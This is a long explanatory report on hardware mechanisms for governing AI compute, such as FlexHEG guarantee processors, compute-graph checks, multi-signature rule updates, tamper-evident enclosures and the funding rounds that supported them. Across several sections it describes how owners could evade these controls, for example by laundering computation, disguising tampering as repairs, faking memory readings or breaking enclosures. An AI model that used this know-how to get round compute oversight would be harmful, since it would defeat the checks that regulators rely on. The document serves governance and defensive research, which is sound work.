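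| Tamper protection | Stops, detects or responds to physical interference | Adapting it to large, hot, fast chips |
| Offline power source | Keeps tamper sensors running when the power is off | Handling a removed or flat battery |

A signed compute report would need the meter, the counter and the cryptography module to work together. If someone corrupts the meter's output on its way to the module, the module will put a valid signature on the wrong number. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want to protect the connections between components as well as the components themselves.

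The same concern applies to whole boards. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines rebuilding consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. One possible defence is component pairing, in which the parts compare identifiers and work only in a recognised combination. This would presumably also stop an operator from replacing a broken part, so pairing could bring back the maintenance problem of the fixed set.

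If an offline licence runs out only after a certain amount of computation, an owner who expects a regulator to stop issuing licences could stockpile enough to finish a large project. An expiry date would prevent this, but only if the chip has a clock that the owner cannot change. Such a clock has to compensate for changes in temperature and pressure, and the owner controls both, along with the power supply.

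Designers also have to decide how much the monitoring equipment can access. Performance counters might be enough to classify a workload, or the monitor might need to inspect the memory of the customer's program. Wider access makes leaks of confidential information more likely and gives attackers more places to look for a flaw.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a cryptography module and secure meters could be enough for some purposes, without a TEE. The module has fewer functions, so it is easier to check, perhaps even by formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to rule out certain kinds of failure. They also suggest that the monitoring could run on a separate processor beside the AI chip, so that it doesn't slow the main work.

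Existing parts need testing before anyone relies on them for governance. Attackers have little reason to target a meter that helps programmers find bugs, but they have much more to gain once a licence or treaty depends on its reading. O'Gara and colleagues make this testing one of their main research priorities.

They also see some security in how quickly AI chips go out of date. If owners replace them every two or three years and each new generation fixes the known flaws, attackers have to keep starting again. Using a variety of designs would also help, because a successful attack would affect only some of the chips. However, defenders would have to evaluate the security of every new design.

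### From the report to conferences and funding

The Center for AI Safety had hoped to publish its white paper early in 2025. O'Gara and colleagues submitted their report on 2 April, more than seven months after the workshop, and it came out in May. It had a ten-minute spotlight talk on 19 July at a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). O'Gara and colleagues used the same abstract for the talk, including its call for further research.

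By then, a much larger conference in Washington had also covered the subject. According to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025), more than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers attended on 31 May and 1 June. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, arranged it with CNAS, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation. The programme covered hardware-enabled mechanisms, export controls, safety evaluations, data-centre security, energy and national defence. A conference that broad can introduce engineers to officials, but it leaves less time for detailed technical questions, such as whether a network switch can detect the rest of a cluster.

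Two of the report's hardware researchers, Bhasin of NTU Singapore and Picek of the University of Zagreb and Radboud University, later returned to the subject among their own colleagues. They organised a seminar in Japan with Kota Yoshida of the research institute AIST. The seminar, NII Shonan Meeting's *Cutting-edge AI and Hardware Security*, was scheduled for 14 to 17 September 2026, according to its description. The organisers planned mornings of brainstorming and afternoons of talks, followed by a written report.

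The seminar's main subject was how AI can help people attack and defend hardware. The description has one sentence on hardware-enabled mechanisms, mostly copied from the abstract of the 2024 workshop's report, and the list of topics doesn't include them. Several listed topics are still relevant, including weaknesses in AI chips and hardware roots of trust. The organisers also warn that attackers can use AI to predict the keys that some physical unclonable functions (PUFs) produce. This matters to anyone hoping to protect AI chips with a PUF, although an enclosure-based PUF works differently and may not have the same weakness.

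Participants could propose other subjects in a survey before the seminar, so governance may have come up more than the description indicates. Even so, the description suggests that hardware security academics still treated these mechanisms as a side interest two years after the workshop.

The funder Longview Philanthropy gave the open questions further attention. Its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for technical work, with a deadline of 6 June 2025. O'Gara works at Longview, and the funding round overlaps considerably with the August report, though Longview does not credit the workshop.

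Longview asked for prototypes of location verification and of the licensing designs by Kulp's team and Petrie. It also wanted people to attack components in current AI chips, such as secure boot, TEEs and the memory that could hold secret keys. This follows the report's advice to test existing components first. Longview was especially interested in flaws that a manufacturer cannot patch after selling the chip.

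Longview proposed sensors that would measure power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions to estimate how much work a chip had done, or to distinguish training from everyday use. A regulator would then be checking on a chip's owner through the same side channels that attackers use. Longview wanted assurances that the sensors would reveal nothing else. That may be difficult, because Bhasin and Picek had already helped to show how much a chip's emissions can reveal about a neural network.

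Longview Philanthropy defined the adversary more precisely than the workshop's report did. O'Gara and colleagues wanted protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Longview thought that regulators could verify the behaviour of typical companies without special hardware, and that openly hostile states would probably succeed in tampering whatever the designers did. It directed its funding towards defending against covert attackers, who fall between these two groups. This gives engineers a definite threat model, but it does not cover the case where an agreement has already collapsed.

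Longview also offered to pay for more workshops, on the grounds that people in hardware security, cryptography, AI safety, machine learning and government do not usually meet.

Cluster configuration had accounted for seven of the 24 questions, but it was not among Longview's four priorities for new mechanisms, which were location verification, offline licensing, limits on how fast model weights can leave a data centre, and the sensors. The call does mention encrypted links between chips as a way to protect weights from theft. If demand for that protection leads chip makers to add encryption circuits, a governance scheme could use them later, but somebody would still have to work out who should hold the keys when the purpose is to restrict the chips' owner.

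## The joint design of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In the proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a small processor beside each AI chip would control the encryption keys that determine which chips can work together. The processor would run rules that several governments could change together. A short memo and an interim report set out the idea in August 2024, and a three-part report, dated April 2025, was published that June.

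The original concept came from David Dalrymple ("davidad"). The interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), lists him and Nora Ammann at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It lists Onni Aarne at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and gives no affiliation for James Petrie, the former Intel firmware engineer. ARIA commissioned the three-part report, so two of its four authors had ties to the client. All four wrote Part I, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which covers the device's purpose and main limits. Petrie and Aarne wrote the other two parts. Petrie is listed first on the technical part and Aarne on the part about international security, which probably reflects who led each.

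The acknowledgements list nine people in 2024 and 21 in 2025, including the original nine, but don't give their roles. Gabriel Kulp and Will Hodgkins, who worked on the report of the August 2024 workshop, are on both lists. None of that report's six academic hardware researchers is on either list, although the technical part cites a survey of secure enclosures co-written by one of them, Vincent Immler. FlexHEG was therefore a joint design mainly in that an engineer and a policy researcher wrote it together. It is hard to tell how much other hardware specialists contributed.

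### What the memo promised

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the unsigned memo, starts from the concern that penalties come too late if a single breach of the rules could cause a catastrophe. The hardware therefore has to prevent the breach.

This leads to two conditions. Nobody should be able to bypass the on-chip check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules as freely as possible without changing the hardware. Because each chip would check itself, governments could supposedly do without a central registry of chips, ways of locating them, or human inspectors.

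The timetable was short. The memo rates the components between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a technology proven in use. The goal was to raise them all to at least 7 and to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

### What the guarantee processor can see and block

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides the device into a guarantee processor, which checks what the AI chip is doing, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the chip from tampering. The interim report called the guarantee processor the "secure processor".

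In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip:

1. Incoming data and instructions wait in a buffer that the guarantee processor can read.
2. The guarantee processor checks them against the current rules. It might work out, for example, whether the next operation would take a training run over a limit.
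3. The interlock lets permitted work through and blocks the rest.
4. Results leave in encrypted form, so that only approved recipients can read them, with a signed record of the work that produced them.

The guarantee processor can supplement the traffic data with other measurements. It might read the AI chip's memory, which contains the model's weights and intermediate results, or the list of instructions the chip received. It might also use performance counters or measure electrical power. Each source has a weakness. For instance, a list of instructions is good evidence only if the chip carried them out. Combining several sources would help, as Kulp's team suggested for meters.

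The interlock lets the designers treat the AI chip as a black box. They don't have to trust its internal reports, and its manufacturer doesn't have to reveal as much about how it works. The flow of data between chips also reveals when thousands of them are training one model, which can't be seen from a single chip because it may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

The disadvantage is that everything on the data path has to be fast. Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second with other chips over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 basic operations. Protecting all NVLink traffic would then take 6.75 × 10^13 operations a second, or about 3% of the chip's capacity. Protecting PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%, and protecting memory traffic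 about 11%.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues assumed 60 operations per byte for encryption alone, citing Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude in a footnote. The 2025 figure is more careful. It comes from counting the steps in the encryption algorithm and adding an allowance for authentication, though the result for NVLink still rounds to 3%.

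Petrie and Aarne think the most promising component for outsiders to modify is the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Data-centre operators can replace it, and Amazon already designs its own. However, in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 chips exchange data through NVLink switches, and the NICs handle traffic between racks. A guarantee processor on the NIC would therefore miss the traffic inside the rack.

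It could try to fill the gap by reading the chips' memory over PCIe. But a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings, and at the time Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked other companies' devices from reading memory this way. The version that outsiders could build soonest therefore falls short of the interlock in the diagram, which controls the only path into the chip.

### From unknown rules to engineering requirements

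A meter that counts clock cycles is enough for Petrie's offline licence. FlexHEG has to support rules that nobody has written yet, since its designers expect both AI and the dangers that worry governments to change. Petrie and Aarne turn this policy aim into a list of technical requirements, including these:

| What policymakers might want | What engineers have to provide |
|---|---|
| Rules that nobody has thought of yet | A processor that can run general-purpose programs |
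| Rules about many kinds of AI work | Access to the chip's data and activity |
| Rules with dates or time limits | A reliable clock |
| Prevention as well as detection | A way to stop the chip without destroying it |
| Checks that keep a model's details secret | Automatic checking inside the device |
| New rules that the owner cannot remove | Secure, authorised updates |

The full list has 25 requirements, up from 18 objectives in the interim report. Many of them limit side effects on the AI chip's ordinary work, such as extra heat, slower connections, false alarms and harder debugging. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an acceptable increase in cost is 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation demands it, and 20% with high-level support.

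The guarantee processor also needs considerable computing power of its own. Ideally, it would have far more than a licence counter needs, enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip and check that the chip's results are genuine.

A general-purpose processor still needs software that can tell whether an activity breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne consider four approaches.

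The simplest approach is to keep detailed logs for an auditor. The device could take snapshots of memory at random times and store a hash of each, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The developer would later have to produce snapshots that match the hashes and explain how the computation got from each snapshot to the next. But the auditor would see confidential information, and checking the explanation could take skilled engineers a long time.

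Automatic scanning, which O'Gara and colleagues had called workload classification, would reveal less information but would make mistakes. A developer could also keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed, at the risk that an improved scanner could later detect it in the old logs. That risk wouldn't stop a developer who didn't mind getting caught.

A third possibility is to let developers use the chips only through software that cannot express forbidden operations. This avoids much of the guesswork, but developers would have to change how they work.

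Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus on a compute graph, a map of every operation and data transfer that led to a result. The developer's software declares each step as it happens, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample to check the declarations. A plan submitted in advance would be easier to analyse, but it doesn't suit models such as sparse mixture-of-experts, where the data determines which few specialised parts of the network process each input.

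The graph requires a daunting amount of record-keeping. If each chip starts ten small programs a second and each program takes a kilobyte to describe, 100,000 chips add a gigabyte to the graph every second. A million chips add ten gigabytes a second, more than a solid-state drive can write. No single device could hold the whole graph, so the guarantee processors would have to divide up the analysis and combine the results. A simpler rule, such as one that counts operations, may need only a short summary, which is why Petrie and Aarne could work that rule out in the most detail.

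### Sending out only the conclusion

The guarantee processors can also reduce detailed records to a short claim before anything reaches a regulator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls the signed records "receipts". Suppose three chips contributed 40, 35 and 20 units of computation to a model. Their guarantee processors could combine the three receipts into a total of 95 and issue a signed statement that the model used fewer than 100 units. The regulator would learn that the developer had kept to the limit, but not the exact total or how much each chip contributed.

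If the device enforces the limit itself, it may not have to report anything. The designers wanted it to work without "phoning home", or secretly sending information to an authority. Updates could arrive by any channel, including offline ones.

Proving that something did not happen takes more information. To show that it has trained no model above a limit, a developer needs receipts for all the work in its data centres. The receipts and records of idle time must together account for the full capacity of the chips, because any unexplained capacity could have gone into a secret training run.

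Software also has to be able to derive the claim from the receipts. It can add up operations, but it can't test "this model is safe", because that claim has no precise technical definition. For claims like this, a regulator's representative might have to study the detailed records in a controlled room and take away only what they could remember. An AI agent might eventually do this job and report only its conclusion.

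### Counting operations without counting them twice

A developer with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its computing power was answering users' questions and 20% was training models, when all of it was going into one large training run. It could also describe successive stages of one run as separate projects. To catch either deception, Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a history of computation to the data. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are calculations on numbers with decimal points.

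The procedure is:

1. The operator switches each AI chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The chip's interlock gives itself a new session ID and sets its count to zero.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock puts its whole log at the front.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are missing from its own log. For sources already there, it keeps the higher figure.

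Here is an example with two chips, extending one of Petrie and Aarne's:

| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A performs another 500 operations | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

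Chip A's log now correctly adds up to 3,500. If each chip had kept only a running total, B would have sent back 3,000, and A would have added that to its existing 2,000. After the last 500 operations, A's total would have been 5,500, because it would have counted the first 2,000 twice.

Chip B's log still has 2,000 for A. That is also correct, because A's last 500 operations cannot have affected any data on B.

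Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes. This is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange, though it would add a lot to a short message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

In a long transfer, the chip might keep computing after the log has gone out and change data that hasn't left yet. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this extra computation to the log, and stops the transfer if the chip exceeds it.

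The method counts every operation that could have contributed to a result. If a chip works on an unrelated job before joining a training run, those operations stay in its log unless the operator restarts it. The total can therefore be too high even when nobody is cheating. It can also be too low if the interlock undercounts its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get an accurate count from performance counters, the program code or power use, so the secure meter from the workshop report remains an unsolved problem.

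A developer could also try to launder operations by saving a partly trained model outside the system and bringing it back as ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the incoming data and sign its hash. Another defence is to delay the output of one run before it can be used in the next. If each run stops at 10^26 operations and its output cannot return for three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30 months.) A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop chips in supposedly separate clusters from working together at the same time.

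### Changing the rules with several signatures

Flexibility would be dangerous if one government could use it to control everyone's chips. The guarantee processor would therefore accept an update only with signatures from enough of the parties on a list. Engineers call this a k-of-n rule, where n is the number of parties on the list and k is the number that must sign. The check goes like this:

1. The guarantee processor calculates a hash of the new firmware.
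2. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, and counts each party only once.
3. It uses each remaining party's public key to check that the signature is genuine and matches the hash.
4. It accepts the update once it has k valid signatures.

If five governments are on the list and three must sign, no two can impose a rule by themselves and any three can block one. A minor change, such as moving a limit within an agreed range, could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. Updates can also change the list and the number of signatures required. Unless such changes require more signatures, three of the five governments could remove the other two.

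An owner might not install an update that makes the rules stricter. This doesn't matter much if the device only verifies claims, because each signed claim identifies the rules behind it. For devices that enforce rules, Petrie and Aarne combine updates with a periodic licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version. With a three-month licence, the owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months.

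Forced updates would also let whoever controls the signatures tighten the rules indefinitely. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024 that chips could always fall back on a permanently approved set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. But by 2025, Petrie and Aarne had noticed that if owners are always entitled to use the fallback version, nobody can make them install a repair when researchers find a security flaw in it.

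Governments would also need to trust the guarantee processor itself. The FlexHEG designers suggest publishing its design and checking sample chips against it. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and having them vote.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, adapt this for two rival blocs of countries. Each bloc would supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different answers. This protects against a back door in one processor, but it also lets a compromised processor lock the device by disagreeing. The duplication also adds overhead, though Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could survive an increase from, for example, 5% to 10%.

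### Software, firmware or new hardware

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips. They describe who would have to do the work and what might go wrong, but they don't give a separate cost for each option.

| Option | Security | Main costs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor | Gives evidence of which software ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else; probably weak against skilled physical attacks | Building the automatic checks, or sharing logs with auditors | Short, since third parties can start with existing hardware |
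| Firmware on existing processors | Can enforce rules and accepts only signed code, but a physical attack may get past the signature check | The manufacturer's help; harder audits of a proprietary chip | Short for simple controls; two to four years for a fuller system if integration is easy |
| Retrofitted hardware | Allows a dedicated, auditable processor, but an attacker may find it easier to disconnect | An enclosure, a more secure supply chain and changes to the data centre | Two to four years if integration is easy |
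| Hardware built into the chip or its circuit board | Offers the best protection and access to data | Several years' work by the designer of each type of chip; harder audits if the functions are spread through the chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last delay has two parts. Petrie and Aarne guess that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They estimate, using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, that older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the process would end between late 2028 and early 2033.

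The same report gives 2027 as the deadline for deployment, because companies were planning to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them for years afterwards. The most secure option would miss that deadline even on the optimistic estimate. That is why Petrie and Aarne spend so much effort on NICs and other parts that someone could replace in an existing server.

The faster options also give up part of the memo's original aim, which was to stop a dishonest developer from doing anything other than what it claimed. TEE-based software can help an honest developer prove what it did. Petrie and Aarne think software might be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide. They also think it is a good place to develop checks that could later move to dedicated hardware.

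### How the proposal changed after the memo

The basic components stayed in the design from 2024 to 2025, but the claims about what it could do became more modest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes Dalrymple's original vision in an appendix and explains why its four authors stopped considering important parts of that vision feasible while writing the report, at least for early versions. They don't say whether any particular engineer persuaded them.

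The original device described in the memo would have enforced rules automatically, with no software bugs and no possibility of physical tampering. It would have made registries and inspections unnecessary, so no authority would have needed to find out who owned a chip or where it was. The researchers concluded that nobody could justify trusting a technology that much before it had seen widespread use. Early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of chip owners and locations.

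Aarne and Petrie go further and propose registries of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and that intelligence agencies look for violations. Part I suggests location checks, which the memo treated as optional, as one of the first uses.

Some rules also turned out to depend on facts that a chip cannot observe. A program that searches for security flaws does much the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A developer might also train several models separately and combine them later, leaving each chip with no sign that it was working on part of a larger system. One proposed remedy is for regulators to look for many similar training runs happening at once, but this again means reporting information to someone outside the device.

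For early versions, the authors also gave up on preventing future governments from adding intrusive rules. To prevent this, the device would need a precise definition of a "backdoor" or of "phoning home", and a permanent layer of firmware that could recognise either in any future update. That firmware would be very difficult to get right the first time, and nobody could correct it later.

The 2025 report gives much more space to devices that verify claims without enforcing anything, partly because a binding international rulebook might look like an attack on national sovereignty. An owner could also choose to bind its chips to a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that it had done so.

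Researchers also became more pessimistic about physical security. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could break into the best existing enclosures. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, though they couldn't estimate the cost per device. Longview Philanthropy took a similar view of openly hostile states in its call for proposals that year. Yet Part I still describes enclosures that would have to resist "even highly-motivated nation states". Such enclosures remained a goal for future research, and Petrie and Aarne's own plan starts with something easier.

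### The four proposed engineering projects

The plan is for a major third-party research programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. Petrie and Aarne divide it into four projects:

| Project | Intended result | Main skills | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident secure enclosure | A way to reveal tampering with AI chips in existing data centres within one to three years | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data-centre operations | 2–10 person-years |
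| Trustworthy guarantee processor | A study of existing NICs and an open-source processor design | Chip design and analysis | 2–4 person-years for the study and 10–40 for the design |
| Accurate compute graph | A language for describing AI work across many chips, and ways to check the descriptions | Applied mathematics, firmware engineering | About 24 person-years |
| Automated guarantee checking | Programs that use the compute graph to decide whether work follows a rule | Computer science, mathematics | 4 person-years for basic rules and at least 10 for more sophisticated ones |

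The estimates total 42 person-years with only basic rules and more than 90 at the high end. They exclude the work of combining the four results into a working system.

The enclosure project requires only tamper evidence, the standard that Ansari later recommended for governance hardware in general. Petrie and Aarne would leave it to a separate project, perhaps run by a government with access to classified research, to develop an enclosure that can resist an openly hostile state. Their team would begin by studying how data centres maintain their equipment. Meta's training run for Llama 3 suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. An attacker could disguise tampering as a repair unless the designers also control how technicians open the enclosures.

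Work on the compute graph and the automatic checks could begin on ordinary computers and programmable network cards, before the secure hardware exists. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with rules about the number of connected chips or the operations behind a result. Harder checks might detect reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or confirm that a developer ran its safety tests properly. They list only mathematics and computer science as the project's main skills. But the team is supposed to prioritize policy-relevant rules, so it would also need someone who could judge which rules regulators were likely to want.

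A third-party team could do much of this work without a chip maker, but it couldn't put the result into a major data centre. Whoever normally manages the NICs would have to agree to replace them, and cloud companies already have their own networking and encryption systems, which would be costly to change. If the new parts were hard to fit, deployment would have to wait for the chip designers to build the functions into their own products.

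## Paying engineering teams to build tamper-resistant prototypes

Donors had agreed to pay engineers to work on parts of a FlexHEG before Petrie and Aarne published their plan in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) called for proposals, with a final deadline of 6 October 2024. In the fund's process, advisers recommend grants to donors. The donors in this round were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, entrepreneur Blake Borgeson, and the Future of Life Institute, which mentions the round in its *2024 Grants*. The contact address for questions began with "nora" and presumably belonged to Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the FlexHEG interim report.

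### What the call asked for

The call referred applicants to the RAND and CNAS reports for examples of mechanisms, and to the memo and interim report for the FlexHEG design. It divided the design into parts that a team could bid for separately, including the interlock, tamper detection, a way to disable the chip and an offline power source. Teams could also apply to attack the designs or challenge the assumptions behind them.

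Funded projects were to take components from technology readiness level (TRL) 2–4 to TRL 6–7 and produce documented prototypes within 12 months. By the usual definitions, a technology at TRL 4 works in a laboratory, a prototype at TRL 6 works in a realistic environment, and a prototype at TRL 7 works in the setting where people will use it. A secure enclosure at TRL 7 would protect a server running in a data centre.

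The fund expected to award its grants by the end of December 2024, so a 12-month project would finish around the deadline in the flexHEGs memo. The call lowered the memo's minimum from level 7 to level 6.

Applicants had to propose conditions for success and a delivery date. One example of success in the call was a prototype that met criteria fixed at the start, delivered with a video of it working, an account of how the team built it, and all the software and circuit diagrams. Another was a published design for one component. If a promising application was vague about success, the fund could ask for specifics before signing a grant agreement. The fund could also add a bonus for finishing by an agreed date, and it asked applicants how they would use extra money to work faster.

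By default, grantees had to release everything under open licences. The main exception was for components that reveal tampering, because publishing their design could help someone get around them. This exception is reasonable, but it conflicts with the call's aim of fully open-source mechanisms that every party to an agreement could audit. A government that distrusts the manufacturer's country is unlikely to accept an enclosure it isn't allowed to examine. Governments might show the design only to each other's inspectors, or let rival laboratories attack samples, but the call didn't include a solution.

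The threat model was more precise. The mechanism had to withstand even states, but as in Rohlf's best case, it could do so by making the attacker pay separately to tamper with each chip. If an attempt costs $20,000 and ruins the chip half the time, an attacker who wants 10,000 working chips has to buy about 20,000 and spend $400 million on the attempts.

### Who received the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nine awards:

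| Recipient | Type | Recommended award |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | Company | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | Company | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | Company | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two-thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one-third) | Universities | $233,000 |
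| Mila, in Quebec | Research institute | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | $22,000 |

The awards totaled $4.1 million, slightly more than the upper end of the fund's estimate. The three companies were to receive about $3.0 million, or 74%. All of Tallinn's $2.7 million went to companies, and all of the Future of Life Institute's $1 million went to universities and nonprofits. Borgeson contributed to every award.

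The four advisers were Matthew Gray, Richard Mallah and two others who weren't publicly named. Each adviser estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the donors decided how much weight to give each adviser. The process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. A project could therefore receive an award without all four considering its engineering sound, although none of them publicly objected to any award.

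The call required deliverables, but the fund's list of awards describes every one as "general support", in Earendil's case for a named project, so calling them engineering contracts would be an exaggeration. Any promises about delivery are in grant agreements that the fund has not published with the list, so outsiders cannot check whether a team met its targets. The fund also warned that some grants might fall through. The list doesn't name the researchers, so Gabriel Kulp's affiliation with Oregon State, for instance, doesn't establish that he worked on the university's project.

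### Keeping attackers out and letting heat escape

TamperSec works on secure enclosures, which were probably the hardest part of the FlexHEG design. Manufacturers have used enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic coprocessors, small devices that store keys and do calculations with them. The highest rating for such devices under the American FIPS 140 standard is level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. Neither company publishes much about its defences, and Petrie and Aarne could not tell how well those defences would withstand an attack by a state.

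An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which makes it difficult to copy these enclosures. If a protective layer raises a chip's temperature by 0.01°C per watt, a 20-watt device runs 0.2°C hotter, while a B200 at full power runs 12°C hotter.

Designers can put the barrier between the chip and its cooling plate, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Or the enclosure can surround both the chip and the cooling plate, but in an air-cooled server it then needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside. Radio sensors could detect changes to the foam's shape.

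Newer racks use liquid cooling, so pipes have to cross the barrier. Engineers can keep outside liquid from entering by circulating the coolant in a sealed loop inside the enclosure and passing its heat to a second loop at the wall.

An attacker could tamper with the AI chip or the signals it sends if only the guarantee processor were enclosed, though that may be easier because the guarantee processor gives off much less heat. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also requires tamper protection beyond the root of trust, wherever confidential data is unencrypted. This includes the hot computing cores, which are an attractive target because a chip has to decrypt data before computing with it.

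Repairs limit how large an enclosure can be. A box built to the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack would need less redesign for each type of chip than a casing fitted around individual chips. But someone who breaks into the box gets access to many chips at once, and technicians have to open it for repairs more often. If each chip has a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year, a box of eight chips has about a 34% chance of needing at least one repair, and a rack of 72 has about a 97.5% chance.

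Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few chips fail. This works better in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in the grid Google uses for its own AI chips. In a grid, the network has to route data around a dead chip.

### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The established way to detect tampering is a mesh, a fine conducting track that runs back and forth through the enclosure wall. A circuit continuously measures the track's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to store electric charge), and the reading changes if someone cuts or moves the track. Other sensors can detect unusual light, radiation, voltage or temperature. Petrie and Aarne would let several sensors raise the alarm independently, so that disabling one wouldn't disable the whole system.

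These sensors need constant power, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the hardware powered even during shipment, with batteries or capacitors as possible backups once it is in use. Batteries restrict the temperatures at which the device can operate and eventually run down, and saving their energy tends to make measurements cruder.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) describes a cover that doesn't need a battery for its security. Its authors include Keng Hoong Wee of DSO National Laboratories in Singapore and Georg Sigl of the Technical University of Munich. The cover's mesh serves as a physical unclonable function (PUF), from which a circuit derives the device's key each time the power comes on. If the key is correct, sensors then monitor the cover for as long as the device is running.

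Deriving the key can take seconds, but Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure may have to respond to some attacks within milliseconds, so the sensors are still necessary while the device is running. The key also needs protection once the circuit has derived it and stored it in working memory. Designers can arrange the parts so that nobody can reach the key without first destroying the mesh.

Using this kind of cover to stop a chip from working is harder than using it to protect data. The encrypted material would have to be something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. But every chip of the same model may use the same firmware, so one leaked copy could unlock them all, even if each cover worked perfectly.

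Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure instead of the wall. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), a transmitter sends a signal through the interior, and a receiver records how the walls and components alter it, which gives a fingerprint of the interior. The fingerprint changes if an object enters or a part moves, and a large enough change sets off an alarm. A single sensor can monitor a whole server this way, without a mesh on every surface.

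This is attractive for a box with openings for air, but Petrie and Aarne note that the tests of the prototype used only metal probes. A server's interior also changes in normal use, because its fans turn and its parts heat up. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) later added a surface with adjustable radio reflections and reported better detection. Both papers come from general research on computer security, not from the FlexHEG round.

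### How the device responds

If the aim is to keep data secret, the device should erase its data and keys when it detects tampering, as some commercial security modules already do. The owner of a large cluster also needs to know which machine has been opened. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip regularly send a message confirming that all is well, so that a missing message prompts an investigation.

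Erasing keys may not be enough when the aim is to keep someone from breaking an agreement with the same chips, so Petrie and Aarne describe ways to destroy the chip:

- Capacitors could charge up during normal operation and release a damaging voltage into important circuits. Engineers could add them without changing the AI chip itself.
- Antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently when a high voltage reaches them, could be spread through the chip in large numbers. The manufacturer would have to include them in the chip's design.
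- A layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

The call also ruled out significant new safety hazards, which counts against using nanothermite in a data center. With any of these methods, a false alarm would be very expensive.

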